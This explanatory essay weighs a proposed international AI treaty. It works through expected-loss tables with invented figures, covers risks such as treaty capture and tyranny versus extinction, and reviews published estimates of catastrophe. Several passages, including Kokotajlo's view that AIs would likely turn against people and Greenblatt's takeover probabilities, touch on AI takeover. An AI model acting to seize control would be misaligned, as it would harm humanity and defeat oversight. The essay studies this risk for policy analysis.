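Many critics of a treaty would rather have domestic regulation. Kokotajlo also wants it to come first, and has suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research, to protect whistleblowers, and to publish the values they train their models to follow. Legislators can usually repeal such rules more easily than they can leave a treaty, and the rules could take effect while diplomats were still talking. Kokotajlo worries that a breakthrough could otherwise start an intelligence explosion during negotiations.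 The main weakness is that American law does not bind Chinese companies, so the stricter the rules are, the more Congress will worry about losing the lead.

Others would have governments deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This would require no global register of chips, but a government without inspectors could easily attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

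Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should keep its lead in AI. If it were well ahead, it could use some of that lead to make AI safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either frighten China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government. They also doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about alignment to give up any of its lead.

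The size of the lead matters too. If the United States is eight months ahead, it can spend at most eight months on extra safety work before China catches up. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. Keeping a lead is a much more reasonable plan for somebody who thinks alignment will take three months.

### Adding up the outcomes

A treaty has more than two possible results, so the fullest comparison adds up all of them. Its expected loss is

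L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + … + pₙℓₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each ℓ is the loss if that outcome happens. Let a loss of 1 be as bad as human extinction. A loss of 0.08 could then mean an 8% chance of extinction, or a certain harm 8% as bad. Each loss should also include the cost of delaying useful AI. The treaty is worth having if L is smaller than the expected loss without it.

The next table uses invented figures for two people who agree about how likely the treaty is to succeed but disagree about how dangerous AI is. One puts the baseline loss at 0.20 and the other at 0.02.

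| Outcome | Probability | Loss, high-risk view | Probability × loss | Loss, low-risk view | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty works | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| It reassures falsely | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.0066 |
| It collapses | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| A small group captures it | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| **Total with the treaty** | 1.0 | | **0.193** | | **0.052** |
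| **No treaty** | | | **0.20** | | **0.02** |

On the high-risk view, the treaty is slightly better than having no treaty, even though it has a 60% chance of making things worse. On the low-risk view, it is more than twice as bad as having none.

Capture accounts for most of the difference. The other three losses are much smaller on the low-risk view because they depend mainly on how dangerous AI is. The loss from capture is the same on both views, since a dictator could use the treaty's powers even if AI were easy to control. Capture therefore makes up about two-thirds of the treaty's expected loss on the low-risk view and less than a fifth on the high-risk view.

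### Which figures reverse the verdict

The treaty's advantage on the high-risk view is only 0.007. Moving three percentage points of probability from success to capture would eliminate it, as would moving slightly more than five points from success to false reassurance. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few points, so the two options are practically tied.

A more optimistic view of collapse would strengthen the case for the treaty. Kokotajlo argues that a failed deal would be no worse than never having made one, because researchers would have learned more about AI in the meantime and governments would probably have destroyed the extra chips. If so, the loss from a collapse would be at most 0.20, and the total would fall to 0.173.

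The low-risk verdict is much harder to reverse. The chance of capture would have to fall from 10% to below 0.7%, and the chance of success would have to rise by the same amount.

The baseline at which the treaty becomes worthwhile lies between the two views. Suppose the losses from success, false reassurance and collapse always have the same proportion to the baseline loss B as on the high-risk view, while the loss from capture stays at 0.35. The treaty is then better when

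0.79B + 0.035 < B

which means when B is above about 0.17. If better safeguards halved the chance of capture and made success more likely instead, the treaty would be worthwhile at any baseline above 0.09. A critic and a supporter who cannot agree on B may therefore still be able to agree on a better treaty.

A government that is unsure which view is right has to weigh the losses under each view as well as how likely each is. If it considers them equally likely, its expected loss is 0.122 with the treaty and 0.11 without it. It should sign only if it is at least 82% confident in the high-risk view, because the treaty would help only a little if that view were right and do much more harm if it were wrong. If better inspections raised the chance of success to 60% and cut the chance of false reassurance to 10%, the required confidence would fall to about 45%.

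thezvi, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, says that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A. The low-risk figures support that advice. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even somebody who expected AI to be easy to control should want Plan A, because the alternatives are more likely to produce a dictator. He could be right if the low-risk baseline of 0.02 leaves out that danger. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship without a treaty, with the same loss of 0.35. That raises the baseline to 0.055, slightly above the treaty's 0.052, provided the treaty prevents such a dictatorship in every outcome except capture.

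### Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

The loss of 0.35 from capture also contains a moral judgement. Suppose it means that a captured treaty has a 35% chance of leading to permanent tyranny, and that permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. People who rank the two differently will get different totals:

| How bad tyranny is compared with extinction | Treaty's loss, high-risk view (0.20 without it) | Treaty's loss, low-risk view (0.02 without it) |
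|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth as bad | 0.160 | 0.018 |
| Half as bad | 0.176 | 0.034 |
| Equally bad | 0.193 | 0.052 |
| One and a half times as bad | 0.211 | 0.069 |

On the high-risk view, the treaty is worthwhile unless tyranny is more than 1.2 times as bad as extinction. On the low-risk view, it is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than about a tenth as bad as extinction.

Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. thedavidsj comes close to that view in warning that a permanent authoritarian society could be worse than no future.

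People living under a tyranny might still have lives worth living, and their descendants might one day be free, whereas extinction would rule out both. But a regime with advanced AI might make billions of people suffer for a very long time. Much depends on whether the regime would in fact be permanent, because a dictatorship that fell after fifty years would be terrible but far less bad than extinction.

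Anyone who gives tyranny more weight must do so both with and without the treaty. If a race had a 10% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, counting tyranny as one and a half times as bad as extinction, rather than equally bad, would add 0.05 to the baseline loss but only 0.0175 to the treaty's loss through capture. A strong fear of tyranny is therefore a reason to reject a treaty only if the treaty makes tyranny more likely.

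### What people have estimated

In a 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nora Belrose put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a global pause worked. Belrose did not expect it to work. With those figures, a successful pause would do more expected harm than good even if tyranny were only a tenth as bad as extinction.

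The comparison leaves out the chance of tyranny without a pause, which Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think could be high in a race. Only the difference between the chances of tyranny with and without a pause counts against pausing. The estimate also assumes a pause that would very likely need global governance to enforce it, and Belrose saw global governance as the main route to tyranny. The estimate may be too high for a treaty like Plan A, which leaves each country to regulate its own companies.

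Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, and thinks AIs would more likely than not turn against people if present conditions continued. By his figures, Plan A would cut the risk by at least 35 percentage points.

An estimate of the risk under a treaty is useful only when compared with the same person's estimate of the risk without one. Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A and Belrose's 1–2% for doing nothing therefore don't show that Plan A is about ten times as dangerous. Kokotajlo's figure is high partly because he thinks alignment is hard, and Belrose would presumably put the risk of misaligned AI under Plan A much lower.

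Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover under five plans, ranging from 7% with strong international cooperation to 75% if developers make almost no effort to prevent one. Charbel Raphael weighted the risk under each plan by that plan's probability and got an average of about 38%. The cooperative plan has a probability of only 5%, and excluding it raises the average to about 40%.

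Countries willing to sign a strong treaty would probably have been unusually careful without one. If they would otherwise have followed the next most careful plan, the treaty would reduce the risk by only six points, from 13% to 7%. Describing its effect as a drop from 40% to 7% is therefore an exaggeration.

Estimates that cover only misaligned AI can also leave out much of the danger. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an essay contest for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if somebody develops AGI by 2070. Other AI-related catastrophes added another 6%.

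A reader who commented on the release of *AI 2040* put the chance of extinction or a complete loss of human control at 98% if research continues roughly as it does now. This reader considered Plan A far too weak because it lets research continue. One of the planners replied that a full shutdown was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

### Why the numbers are judgements

No society has built superintelligence before, so nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe against past outcomes, the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Kokotajlo described his group's probabilities for Plan A's adoption as "just our guesses".

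The estimates also use different conditions, periods and definitions of "doom", according to Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*. One person may mean extinction by 2100, while another includes any permanent loss of human control. Some people who publish estimates also lead or fund AI companies, so they have an interest in how dangerous the public thinks AI is.

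Evidence can improve some of the figures more than others. Trials with hidden test sites can show how often inspectors fail, and the history of arms control shows roughly how long treaties last. Kokotajlo said he might favour a shutdown if he were convinced that international deals could stay stable for decades, but would want a faster plan if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to take over the world. Evidence about how difficult it will be to align a superintelligence is much harder to find, and Kokotajlo and Belrose disagree most about that figure.
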